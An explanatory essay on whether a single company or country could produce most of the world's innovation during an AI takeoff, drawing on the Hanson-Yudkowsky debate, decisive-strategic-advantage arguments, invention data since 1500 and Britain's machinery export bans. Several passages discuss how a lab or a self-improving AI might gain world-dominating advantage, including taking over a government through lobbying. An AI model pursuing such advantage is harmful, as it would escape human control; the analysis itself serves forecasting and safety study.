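# Could one actor produce most of the world's innovation? The evidence from history, economics and the AI industry

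## What it would mean for one actor to produce most of the world's innovation

Innovation means making new techniques, products and results, such as a steam engine, a vaccine, a mathematical proof or a cheaper way to train a neural network. Historians and economists measure it by counting inventions or patents, or by estimating gains in efficiency. Some countries and companies have innovated far more than others, and economic historians have worked hard to explain why.

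The question has become more pressing because AI companies are working to automate AI research, which means having AI systems do most of the work of designing and training better AI systems. Some people expect a *local takeoff*, in which AI ability rises rapidly inside the first project to succeed and the company or country behind it pulls away from everyone else. Others expect a *distributed takeoff*, in which many projects of similar strength improve together. Earlier technological leaders also had better tools, secrets and head starts, so their record is some evidence about which expectation is right. Interpreting that record requires care about who the leader is and what it can capture.

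### Three kinds of capture

People who say that one actor will "capture" innovation may mean that it will make most new innovations, keep most of their value, or be the only one able to use them. An actor's *production share* is the fraction of the world's new innovations that it makes. Its *value share*, which economists call appropriability, is the fraction of an innovation's benefit that it keeps as profit. Its *access* is the set of innovations it can use, whoever made them.

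An actor can have any one of these without the others. Suppose the world produces 100 new techniques in a year and one company makes 80 of them. It publishes everything, rivals copy the techniques within weeks, and competition pushes prices down to cost. The company has a production share of 80 percent, but almost no profit and no technique that others lack. Now suppose it makes only 5 of the 100, but holds strong patents and licenses each technique to anyone who will pay nearly what it is worth. It might keep 90 percent of the benefit of its inventions without shutting out anyone willing to pay. Finally, suppose 100 laboratories each invent one technique and keep it secret, and an intelligence service copies all 100. Only the service can use the whole set, though it has invented nothing and earned nothing.

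Most real cases are mixtures. Economists call knowledge that others use without paying its full worth a *spillover*, and the spread of a technique from its place of origin to other users *diffusion*. Large spillovers reduce the inventor's value share and widen everyone's access, but don't change the production share. A country could therefore lead the world in inventions for a long time and gain rather little money or power from them.

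### Companies, countries and blocs

The result also depends on who counts as the actor. The economist Robin Hanson observed in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) that Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more on everyone outside it. The advantage is therefore modest if the actor is Britain alone, but larger if it is Western Europe as a whole.

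A laboratory, a company, a country and a bloc of countries differ in more than size. A country's production share adds up the work of thousands of firms and universities that hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so the country's share can be high even if every firm's share is low. A country can close its borders to goods and people, and it has an army. A company usually has to sell something to pay for its research, its engineers can resign and join a competitor, and the government it operates under can take it over.

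Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, reports a disagreement on this point in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that a major world power might pull ahead in technology and then easily win a war, but he did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small entities often gain control of large ones, so a company would not need to fight a government if it could take one over through lobbying and activism.

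So a country's monopoly is weak evidence that a company could hold one. Evidence that countries failed to keep secrets is a better guide to whether a company would fail too, but the comparison is imperfect. Kokotajlo points out that spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from a whole economy. A company guarding its research for two or three years may have an easier job.

### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

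The argument over local takeoff goes back to a series of posts that Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote on a blog they shared in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the takeoff.) Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, that would leave one AI far smarter than anything else. He noted that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson did think the world economy might soon start doubling every week to month, but he could not see why one project should get most of the growth.

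Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge with costs so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real attempt he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued that the loop of self-improvement never closed, because the tools improved the engineers' software but not their brains.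 Both explanations predict that Engelbart's team would fail, so its failure isn't evidence for one over the other.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor beats the second best. Unequal resources, prizes that help the winner win again, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices all widen the gap. Information leaks, shared standards, and firms that need each other's products narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added how much competitors differ in design and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He focused mostly on these two factors and on how a competitor's improvements to itself would compound.

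By December they had narrowed their disagreement to what Hanson called "the real sticking point," which "seems to be locality." He traced it to the difference between an AI system's content and its architecture. Content is the mass of small modular parts, which developers can trade. Architecture is the few features on which everything else depends. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers keep to common standards, the whole sector may grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. A local takeoff needs one team to find many powerful improvements to architecture in a row. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. He thought this was far too little, because he put the growth that Yudkowsky had in mind at over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky rejected that figure.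 He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it mastered molecular nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson later proposed a test for the *lumpiness* of progress, meaning how far it comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones.

Yudkowsky's case also rested on how little AIs could share. In 2008 nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI program. Every project had its own design, and it is much easier to change one's own code than to sell the change to someone whose code is different. Improvements would therefore stay with the project that made them, as would the further gains that built on them. This part of the argument is weaker now, because the leading companies have since converged on one broad family of neural-network designs, so a technique that works at one company has a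 fair chance of working at another.

A later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), describes the two outcomes as opposite ends of a range. At the local end, a small number of projects keep most of their research secret, and their AIs are too different to exchange improvements. One AI then finds a basic algorithmic advance that no other project has, and its final gains come so fast that a seven-day lead becomes a wide technological gap. At the distributed end, a great many projects have AIs that trade code and ideas freely. Developers earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to themselves, projects that fall behind can catch up easily, and most of each AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world. These conditions need not occur together, so mixed outcomes are possible.

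Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, compared the distributed view to the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread among many factions that trade or steal technology. Proponents of this view also argue that coalitions would form to offset any frontrunner's advantage.

### Why the leading nation has not left the others behind

Anyone who expects a local takeoff has to explain why the leading country is not vastly ahead of the runner-up, a puzzle Yudkowsky raised in a 2013 paper. Knowledge helps people find more knowledge, so if the returns increase, a country that knows more should learn faster. Suppose two countries exchange nothing and one starts 10 percent ahead. If each country's growth rate rises with what it already knows, the leader grows faster and its percentage lead widens every year.

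His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. He compared China, then growing at about 8 percent a year, with Australia, at about 3 percent. At those rates, China's output doubles relative to Australia's in about fifteen years. China was growing faster because it was catching up on knowledge that others had already produced and that it could import cheaply, not because it invented more. However much of the world's knowledge the leading nations produced, they did not have sole access to it.

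Growth rates are a rough measure of this, since they also reflect investment and policy. But the answer fits what happened to societies that had little contact with others. The Americas had almost no exchange with Eurasia before 1492, and by then they were far behind in ships, metals and weapons.

Yudkowsky took his example of a case with no exchange at all from biology. Hominids kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because useful mutations in the hominid line could not enter the chimpanzee gene pool. A self-improving AI could pull ahead in the same way if its improvements were specific to its own unusual code and useless to any other system. It could also use its discoveries to improve the machinery that produces them, which no country has been able to do. People have always used their discoveries to improve their tools and schools, never to make their brains larger or faster.

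If the returns on AI self-improvement are large enough, the other conditions hardly matter. Suppose a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence within five seconds. The runner-up will not find the same trick in those five seconds. Yudkowsky offered this as an extreme case that he did not find plausible, but large returns were his main reason for leaning towards a local takeoff. He still called the distributed outcome "not completely unthinkable", both because of Hanson's arguments and because open-source chess programs had improved faster when their developers shared algorithms.

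Hanson drew a different lesson from history in *Outside View of Singularity*. He counted perhaps four jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and argued that the first movers gained less from each new one. As people got better at sharing information, new insights could spread without their holders displacing everyone else, and as economies became interdependent, small groups found it harder to displace others. A commenter objected that farming and industry are hard to keep secret and easy to copy, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. The trend rests on only four cases, and the objection challenges Hanson's explanation for it. If AI research leaks less than farming did, the trend could reverse.

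### How much faster than everyone else

Hanson returned to the question in 2014, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which treats a single project's victory as a serious possibility. Hanson argued that a project can overtake the world only if it innovates faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else is already trying to innovate faster too. Better software helps people write better software, but this gives the project little advantage if the effect is nearly as strong outside it. Secrecy keeps rivals from building on the project's gains, but the project then loses the revenue from selling them. Hanson regards intelligence as many separate skills, and he doubted that a small team could get ahead in enough of them at once.

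The condition is easy to write down. Let the project have resources *r* and produce *p* innovations per unit of resources, and let the rest of the world have *R* and *P*. The project's production share is

*pr* / (*pr* + *PR*),

which exceeds one half only when *p*/*P* is greater than *R*/*r*. A project with a ten-thousandth of the resources of everyone else must be more than ten thousand times as productive.

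*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces an extract from a later book by Hanson. The extract adds theft to the condition, so that the small team must become better at some mixture of innovating and stealing than the rest of the world combined. Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt that this will happen, including that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites do not support such unqualified claims, and Muehlhauser agreed.

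The condition is somewhat too strict for a secretive project, which can use what others publish as well as the ideas it keeps to itself. If it makes 5 of the year's 100 ideas and everyone else publishes the other 95, it has about 5 percent more ideas to work with than they do. If it makes 30, it has 100 ideas to their 70, or 43 percent more, even though it produced well under half of the total. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo guesses, without giving a derivation, that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage.

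Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on his chapter about the idea, quotes this definition. An actor could have such an advantage without using it. A very capable AI also does not automatically give anyone this advantage. KatjaGrace notes that copies of one AI might together outperform all of humanity but serve many different owners, in which case no single party would have the advantage.

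In a guest passage for the same session, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He did not show his working, but one can reconstruct it from round figures for 2014. A 10,000-fold increase would turn $1 billion into $10 trillion, about an eighth of the roughly $80 trillion the world economy produced each year. When a participant challenged him, Christiano said that a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with "a modest fraction of total output", and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The table extends the calculation to other targets and to a project that starts with $100 billion.

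| Target | Approximate size in 2014 | Rise needed from $1 billion | Rise needed from $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on research (about 2 percent of output) | $1.6 trillion | 1,600-fold | 16-fold |
| World military spending | $1.8 trillion | 1,800-fold | 18-fold |
| One eighth of world output | $10 trillion | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |
| All of world output | $80 trillion | 80,000-fold | 800-fold |

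This calculation is crude because it treats a dollar of budget as a dollar of output and assumes that a gain in productivity applies to everything the team might want to do. Still, it shows that the rise an actor needs depends heavily on its starting size. A country with a quarter of world output needs only a threefold rise to equal everyone else combined. An actor would also need a much smaller rise to match the world's research effort than to match the world's economy, so it could produce most of the world's innovation well before it came close to domination.

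The participant who challenged Christiano, diegocaleiro, thought the 10,000-fold requirement was too strong. diegocaleiro argued that a project could control the right part of the world's economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, without controlling half of it, and that it could steal instead of producing. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world, and that governments would more likely confiscate a dominant firm's assets than let the firm plunder everyone else. He allowed that if AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent, but he thought this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

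Another participant, JoshuaFox, cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others answered that imported disease accounted for much of their success and that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could find local allies too. The conquests do support the claim that an actor can gain far more control than its share of the economy would suggest. They are poor evidence about innovation, because the conquistadors had not invented their ships and steel.

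### Production share, value share and lag

Historical cases can inform the dispute through measures such as an actor's production share and value share. The production share is the fraction of the world's innovation that the actor produces. It can vary greatly depending on whether we count patents, proofs or efficiency gains, and on who counts as part of the actor. The value share is the fraction of an innovation's total benefit, including gains to customers and imitators, that the innovator keeps as profit. It matters to a takeoff because profits pay for the next round of research.

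The *lag* is how long the first actor to reach an ability has it before the next one does. It has to be measured in months or years, because a lead in ideas can grow while the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo withdrew a central argument of his 2019 post after noticing that he had confused the two. How long a lag must be before it matters depends on how fast everything else is changing. He thinks a thirty-year lead was plausibly enough for a decisive strategic advantage during the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, then by the same reasoning the lead needed would be between three years and about four months.

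## Where the world's inventions have come from since 1500

For most of the last three centuries, one or two countries have produced half of the world's inventions. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) reached this result in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* by counting inventions from the earliest hunting weapons to 1999 and assigning each one to a country. Their count gives an estimate of each country's share over five centuries. Patents, the usual measure, allow worldwide comparisons only for recent decades, and patent offices differ in what they accept.

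### How the count works

The dataset starts with every English Wikipedia article tagged as science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model, used each article's title and a short description to classify whether it was about a technological innovation. Its instructions excluded people, events, companies, individual dams and bridges, and minor versions of a product, so the iPhone would count but the iPhone 13 would not. For each remaining article, the model recorded the year the technology first worked, the country where it was first built, the type of inventor and the field of use. If the article gave no clear answer, the model supplied one from its general knowledge. Removing duplicates and inventions that never worked left 54,079 innovations. The dataset ends in 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet cover later inventions fully.

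This method has weaknesses. Every innovation counts equally, whether it is the transistor or a minor tool, and counts for only one country. One worked example in the instructions assigns CRISPR gene editing to the United States because of research at Berkeley, although Emmanuelle Charpentier, who shared the Nobel Prize for it, was then working in Sweden. Dates can also be wrong. The dataset puts the high-pressure steam locomotive in 1836, but Richard Trevithick ran one in 1804. An error of that size has little effect on the results, because the authors add up each country's innovations over the previous fifty years.

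For 1970 to 1999, they also ranked countries by Wikipedia innovations per person and by patent applications per person, and the two rankings agreed well.

### Britain, then the United States

Among the 63 countries with long enough records of economic output, Britain's share of innovations rose to about half by 1800 and had fallen below a tenth by 1990. The American share rose from almost nothing, passed Britain's around 1890, and reached about seven tenths. Over the last three centuries, the one or two countries that produced half of these innovations had less than a tenth of the world's population and less than half of its economic output.

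The leading countries were ahead in many fields at once. Buera and colleagues checked whether countries rose because they happened to specialise in a field that became important, such as engines or electronics, and found that changes within the country explained much more. Innovations by companies and individuals were about as concentrated in a few countries as those by universities and governments. Mathematics was even more concentrated than technology until the end of the nineteenth century. Nobody can patent a theorem, so patent law is unlikely to be the main reason that a few countries dominate. Buera and colleagues suspect that creative people are more productive when they work near each other.

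Income is spread much more evenly across countries than invention. Since 1500, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across countries divided by the mean) has been around two for innovations per person but below one for output per person. Australia, Canada, Belgium and Spain all became rich while inventing relatively little. Between 1950 and 2000, output per person grew about elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China, though both had few inventions of their own. Switzerland had by far the most innovations per person but grew no faster than countries that invented much less.

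### Growth outside the leading country

These countries could grow because they had access to techniques from elsewhere. To test this, Buera and colleagues measured how output per person changed in the ten years after a country, or the world's leading innovator, became more inventive. A country's own innovations predicted faster growth at home, more strongly before 1900 than after. The leader's innovations predicted faster growth in other countries, and this relationship was stronger after 1900. The poorest quarter of countries gained less than the richest quarter, even after the researchers allowed for distance from the leader.

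The result fits Yudkowsky's argument that other countries keep up by importing knowledge. But in the regression, the leader's count in any given year is the same for every country, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that helped every country at that time, such as the recovery after 1945.

A second test largely avoids this problem. The authors divided technology into six fields and checked whether a burst of innovation by the leader in one field preceded more innovation in the same field abroad. It did, and there was almost no effect on other fields. We would expect this pattern if inventors abroad were learning particular techniques from the leader, and it is harder to explain by a general boom. The effect on other countries' inventions was modest, though, and those countries gained more from using the leader's techniques than from inventing.

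### Two barriers to foreign ideas

Buera and colleagues built a model to explain why invention is so much more concentrated than income. In the model, people can do research, turn existing ideas into products, or work in production. A new idea combines something original with an insight from an older idea, so researchers do better when they know more of what others have found.

Foreign ideas arrive after a random delay. In each decade, an idea that has not yet reached a country has a fixed chance *φ* of getting there. The chance that it has arrived after *k* decades is therefore

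1 − (1 − *φ*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Each country has two values of *φ*, one for producers adopting foreign techniques and one for inventors building on foreign ideas. The authors estimated both from output and innovation in the 63 countries between 1500 and 1999. A country may be poor because it is cut off from foreign techniques or because it uses them badly. A burst of invention abroad helps distinguish the two cases, because output responds quickly in an open country and only after a long delay in a closed one.

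| Country | Chance per decade, adoption | Chance per decade, research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.971 | 0.842 |
| United States | 0.913 | 0.054 |
| United Kingdom | 0.857 | 0.918 |
| Germany | 0.602 | 0.770 |
| Japan | 0.354 | 0.258 |
| China | 0.081 | 0.013 |

The two American figures apply to ideas from the same continent. Ideas from another continent travel more slowly, so the paper divides the adoption figure by 2.05 and the research figure by 1.31. For ideas from Europe, the American chances are therefore about 0.45 for adoption and 0.04 for research. After twenty years, American producers can use 69 percent of a given set of European techniques, but American inventors can build on only 8 percent of the ideas and would need about 165 years to reach half.

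Taken literally, this is hard to believe. Many American chemists and physicists trained at German universities before 1914, and they didn't need a century to absorb what they learned there. The model also leaves out migration, so it attributes a European scientist's work in America to higher American research productivity rather than to an inflow of foreign ideas. A more cautious reading is that American inventiveness rose steadily regardless of how inventive other countries were at the time. The discount for research ideas from other continents is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 226.

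The model is more useful for showing that the two barriers have different effects. If every country could adopt foreign techniques within a decade, average output per person in 1990 would be about 2.6 times as high. Most of the gain would go to poor, isolated countries such as Zambia and Uganda, and the United States would gain about 1 percent. If every country's researchers could instead use foreign ideas within a decade, nearly all countries would gain by a similar factor, about 2.5 on average, and their ranking would change little. If every country's chance of adoption were capped at 0.05, Belgium, Denmark and New Zealand would each lose more than 60 percent of their output, while the United States would lose almost nothing. In the model, then, a leader that develops most of the techniques it uses depends much less on other countries' techniques than they do on its techniques.

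Faster innovation also widens the gap between countries, even if the barriers stay the same. Suppose the stock of ideas grows by a fraction *g* each decade. The authors' equations imply that a country can use a share

*φ*(1 + *g*) / (*φ* + *g*)

of the ideas that others have produced in earlier decades. With *φ* at 0.45, the share is 90 percent if the stock grows by 10 percent a decade, but only 62 percent if it doubles. More of the stock is recent, so less of it has had time to spread. Buera and colleagues use this to help explain why incomes diverged so much after the Industrial Revolution. If AI sped up invention but not diffusion, countries would diverge for the same reason, without anyone becoming more secretive.

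### Why leadership lasts so long

Around 1800, Britain was about ten times as inventive as the average innovating country. In the model, better access to ideas accounts for a factor of only about 1.35. Almost all the rest comes from "research productivity", which means whatever population and access to ideas do not explain. It could include good institutions, a culture that values invention, or many other things.

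Research productivity changes very slowly. The authors estimate that a country keeps 99 percent of its lead from one decade to the next, apart from new shocks. At that rate, a lead shrinks by about 10 percent in a century and takes almost 700 years to halve. At 96 percent, the lower end of their interval, halving would still take about 170 years.

Britain lost its position much sooner than this because new shocks keep occurring. In a typical decade, a shock raises a country's research productivity by about 37 percent or lowers it by about 27 percent. Over a century, the shocks typically multiply or divide that productivity by about 2.6, so a rival with a long run of good shocks can overtake the leader, though rarely in only a few decades. This account describes how leadership has changed but doesn't explain why British or American research became productive.

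America also benefited from its size. Ideas spread faster within a country than between countries, so as the population grew, each American inventor had more American ideas to build on. By the late twentieth century, access to ideas accounted for about a third of the American lead.

Leadership lasts even longer for continents than for countries. A leading country's ideas reach its neighbours first and help them invent, so the next leader is more likely to come from the same continent. This fits Hanson's observation that Britain did not pull far ahead of its neighbours. The mechanism requires foreign ideas to help local inventors more than they hurt them by competing with local inventions and making research less profitable. Buera and colleagues estimate that the help is stronger, but their interval for how readily people switch occupations when pay changes is wide enough to allow the opposite.

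### Does Wikipedia favour American inventions?

An English-language encyclopedia might contain too many inventions from English-speaking countries. Buera and colleagues checked this by dividing the number of Wikipedia innovations by the number of patent applications for 1960 to 1999. Britain had about 1 innovation per 1,000 applications, much the same as France, Germany and Italy, so the encyclopedia's language alone does not seem to affect the count much. The United States had between 3 and 7 innovations per 1,000 applications for most of the period.

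The authors think American research produced more of the major inventions that deserve an article on English Wikipedia. But American volunteers write much of the site, and they may know more about American inventions. If bias explained the whole difference, the American share would fall from about 70 percent to between 25 and 44 percent.

Spending on research and development (R&D) suggests that the correction should be smaller. The United States accounted for 69 percent of the world's R&D spending in 1960, according to *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF. The innovation share for 1990 covers the previous fifty years, so around seven tenths is plausible for that period. The United States was almost certainly the largest producer of inventions, but its exact share is much less certain.

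### How long technologies took to reach other countries

A second problem is that the model holds each country's chances of learning from abroad constant for five hundred years, an assumption the paper calls "clearly restrictive". China's single adoption figure, 0.081, has to cover both the Mao era and the export boom that followed.

Direct evidence suggests that diffusion has become faster. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. That average wait corresponds to a chance of about 0.22 per decade in the Buera model, close to the figures for Mexico and Taiwan. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' levels of use converged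 three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

A country can have access to a technology and still get much less from it than the leading country does. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separated the delay before a technology reaches a country from how intensively people there then use it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), applied this approach to 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and renewable energy. The average delay was 41 years, and developing countries used the technologies only about 53 percent as intensively as advanced countries did.

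These averages include many poor countries, so they greatly overstate the leader's advantage over its closest rivals. In the Buera estimates, a technique typically takes little more than a decade to reach a rich European country from a neighbour. Britain tried to lengthen this delay by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but its techniques spread abroad anyway.

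### A country is many inventors

The American share combines the work of many competing inventors, and the model assumes that they learned a lot from each other. In the model, an inventor earns royalties on an idea only for its first decade, after which every researcher in the inventor's country can use it.

If a single company and other American firms kept their ideas secret from each other, the company would lose the large pool of domestic ideas that contributed to the national lead. It could still get ahead if its own researchers, human or AI, produced enough ideas to replace that pool. The national figures cannot show how likely this is, because no company in the period came close to doing a whole country's research.

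### Who does the world's research now

The innovation count ends in 1999, when China's rise in research had barely begun. R&D spending measures effort rather than results, but it is available up to 2024. Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues estimated for WIPO in *End of Year Edition* (2025) that the world spent $2.87 trillion on R&D that year. The figures are in 2015 prices and adjusted for how much a given sum buys in each country.

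| Country or bloc | R&D spending in 2024 | Share of world total | Change in share since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $786 billion | 27 percent | up more than 23 points |
| United States | $782 billion | 27 percent | down 9.7 points |
| European Union | $424 billion | 15 percent | not given |
| Japan | $186 billion | 6 percent | down 7.2 points |

China and the United States are tied only when spending is adjusted for price differences between the two countries. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. Exchange rates probably understate China's effort, since Chinese researchers cost less, but the usual adjustment reflects prices across the whole economy and may not suit laboratory equipment or computer chips. On either measure, the US share is well below its 1960 level of 69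 percent.

Even the largest companies each account for a small share of business R&D. The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* covers the 2,000 companies that spend most on R&D, which together account for over 90 percent of business-funded R&D. They spent €1,446 billion in 2024. Amazon spent the most, €65.3 billion according to a briefing by the Turkish foundation İKV, or about 4.5 percent of the total. Science|Business' *Growth in EU private R&D investment slows* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together spent around 15 percent, twice their share a decade earlier.

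Amazon's figure needs some caution, because the company reports R&D differently from other companies and earlier editions of the Scoreboard left it out. Alphabet came first in the previous edition, with €39.8 billion in 2023, according to the Joint Research Centre's *EU companies lead global R&D investment growth, breaking decade-long trend* (2024). That was about 3 percent of the total.

Governments and universities also do research, so a company's share of all R&D is lower still. The OECD puts the world total at about $3.8 trillion in 2024 prices, which makes Amazon's share a little under 2 percent. To produce more than half of the world's innovation, a company with that share would need to get about 55 times as much from each dollar as everyone else. China or the United States, with 27 percent each, would need only about 2.7 times as much.

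## Britain's ban on exporting machinery and skilled workers

From 1718 to 1824 Britain banned recruiting its skilled workers for employers abroad, and until 1843 it banned exporting many of the machines they used. This is the clearest historical case of an innovation leader trying to keep its techniques at home. Britain had a lot to protect, since it was making about half of the world's inventions by 1800.

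### What the laws covered

Parliament extended the ban as new industries grew. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the statutes, starting with a 1695 act on textile equipment. The 1718 act covered artisans, and several more between 1749 and 1786 covered textile and metalworking tools. By 1786 the ban also applied to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. A 1799 act made it a crime to entice coal miners abroad.

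Recruiters faced the heaviest penalties. A summary of the laws in The Gazette, the government's official journal, lists a £500 fine and a year in jail for each artisan enticed abroad. The fine was roughly ten years' pay for a skilled worker, and the penalty doubled for a second offence. Artisans already abroad had six months to come home after a warning from a British ambassador or consul. If they stayed away, they lost their land and goods in Britain and the right to inherit more. Anyone who shipped out tools for making wool or silk cloth forfeited them and paid £200. Later acts extended these penalties to cotton, linen, iron and steel machinery, and to models and plans of it.

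The government relied on customs officers and informers, and rewarded them with half of the fines and half of the proceeds from seized tools. Officers could search a ship for machines, but a spinner travelling without luggage was hard to tell from other passengers. Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who swore a false oath to take his cutlery tools out of England.

Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, the department that coordinated the ban. He concluded that officials were ingenious but that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned blog post about his article, adds that smugglers could buy insurance against discovery.

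### How the techniques got out

Samuel Slater's emigration is the most famous case. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered machine for spinning cotton, in 1769 and opened his first mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. Slater was apprenticed to Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's former partner, and learned how the machines worked and how to manage a mill. In 1789 he sailed for New York without any drawings.

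The merchant Moses Brown of Rhode Island had already bought American copies of English spinning machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater joined Brown's firm, rejected most of the equipment and rebuilt it from memory with the help of local carpenters and blacksmiths. The new machines were spinning cotton at Pawtucket by December 1790, nineteen years after Cromford opened. Men who had worked with Slater then set up their own mills. Brown had bought copies of the machines without Slater's help, so Slater's main contribution was knowing how to make them work.

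William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, took wool-spinning machinery to what is now Belgium. After working in Russia and Sweden, he reached Verviers in 1799 and built machines for a local cloth maker. The town was then under French rule, and France was at war with Britain. In 1807 he opened a machine works in Liège so that other manufacturers could buy British-style machines without smuggling them. His son John founded a larger works at Seraing in 1817 with the Dutch king's support. He added a coke-fired blast furnace in the 1820s, and the works built Belgium's first locomotive in 1835. Within about 35 years, the family had gone from copying textile machines to making iron, steam engines and railway equipment.

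The French government organised the copying of British technology. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French Bureau of Commerce for several decades. He collected samples and details of English methods and recruited English workers. Parliament passed some of its export laws in response. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between the two countries, describes how France kept acquiring British workers and machines despite the early law against it.

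| Technique | In use in Britain | In use abroad | Delay | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting iron with coke | 1709 | Le Creusot, France, 1785 | 76 years | An English ironmaster working for the French |
| Spinning jenny | about 1764 | France, about 1771 | 7 years | Holker's family |
| Water-powered cotton mill | 1771 | Ratingen, Germany, about 1784 | 13 years | Spying |
| Water-powered cotton mill | 1771 | Pawtucket, United States, 1790 | 19 years | Slater |
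| Machine-spun wool | 1770s | Verviers, 1799 | about 25 years | Cockerill |
| Power loom | late 1780s | Waltham, United States, 1814 | about 27 years | An American merchant's visit to British mills |

Some of these delays had little to do with secrecy. Even British ironmasters mostly used charcoal until the 1750s, and the early power looms worked badly. For cotton spinning, the most valuable of these techniques, the delay was seven to twenty years.

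In a later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, Jeremy found that the spread of cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant artisans. The importing country then adapted the machines to its own wages, materials and institutions, which was itself a kind of invention. According to the economic historian Joshua Rosenbloom, the United States was a minor producer of cotton textiles in 1800 and the second largest in the world by mid-century. Its machine builders led the development of ring spinning, a faster successor to Arkwright's method.

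### Why Parliament gave up

In 1824 Parliament repealed the laws that banned artisans from emigrating, after a committee reported that these laws did more harm than good. It kept the ban on exporting machinery because cotton manufacturers feared foreign competition, but let the Board of Trade license exports that seemed harmless. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the official record of a Commons debate in February 1841, shows that this compromise worked badly.

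William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade in the 1820s, had decided to allow exports of heavy machines that contained a lot of raw material and to restrict light, ingenious ones. In practice, according to the MP Emerson Tennent, customs officers passed any machine driven by a screw at least an inch and a half in diameter. Tennent also compared the policy to giving foreigners the tree but refusing to send them the fruit, because exporters could freely ship "tools", including the huge lathes and planing machines used to build other machines.

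Smugglers moved much of the rest. Britain's machine makers estimated the average premium for smuggling out a cotton mill's entire machinery at 25 percent. One exporter shipped five hundred cutters for finishing woollen cloth under the name of "chaff cutters", which are farm tools. Another, applying for a licence, told the official that the machine would leave within a day with or without one. Legal exports also rose, from £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840.

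The machine makers wanted the ban lifted, so they had a reason to exaggerate how easy smuggling was. But Tennent was undecided about free export, and he described what he had seen himself. An institute in Berlin had models or originals of every complex spinning machine used in England, and claimed to receive improvements as soon as they appeared. A new machine works in Hamburg had an English director, workers and tools, and burned English coal.

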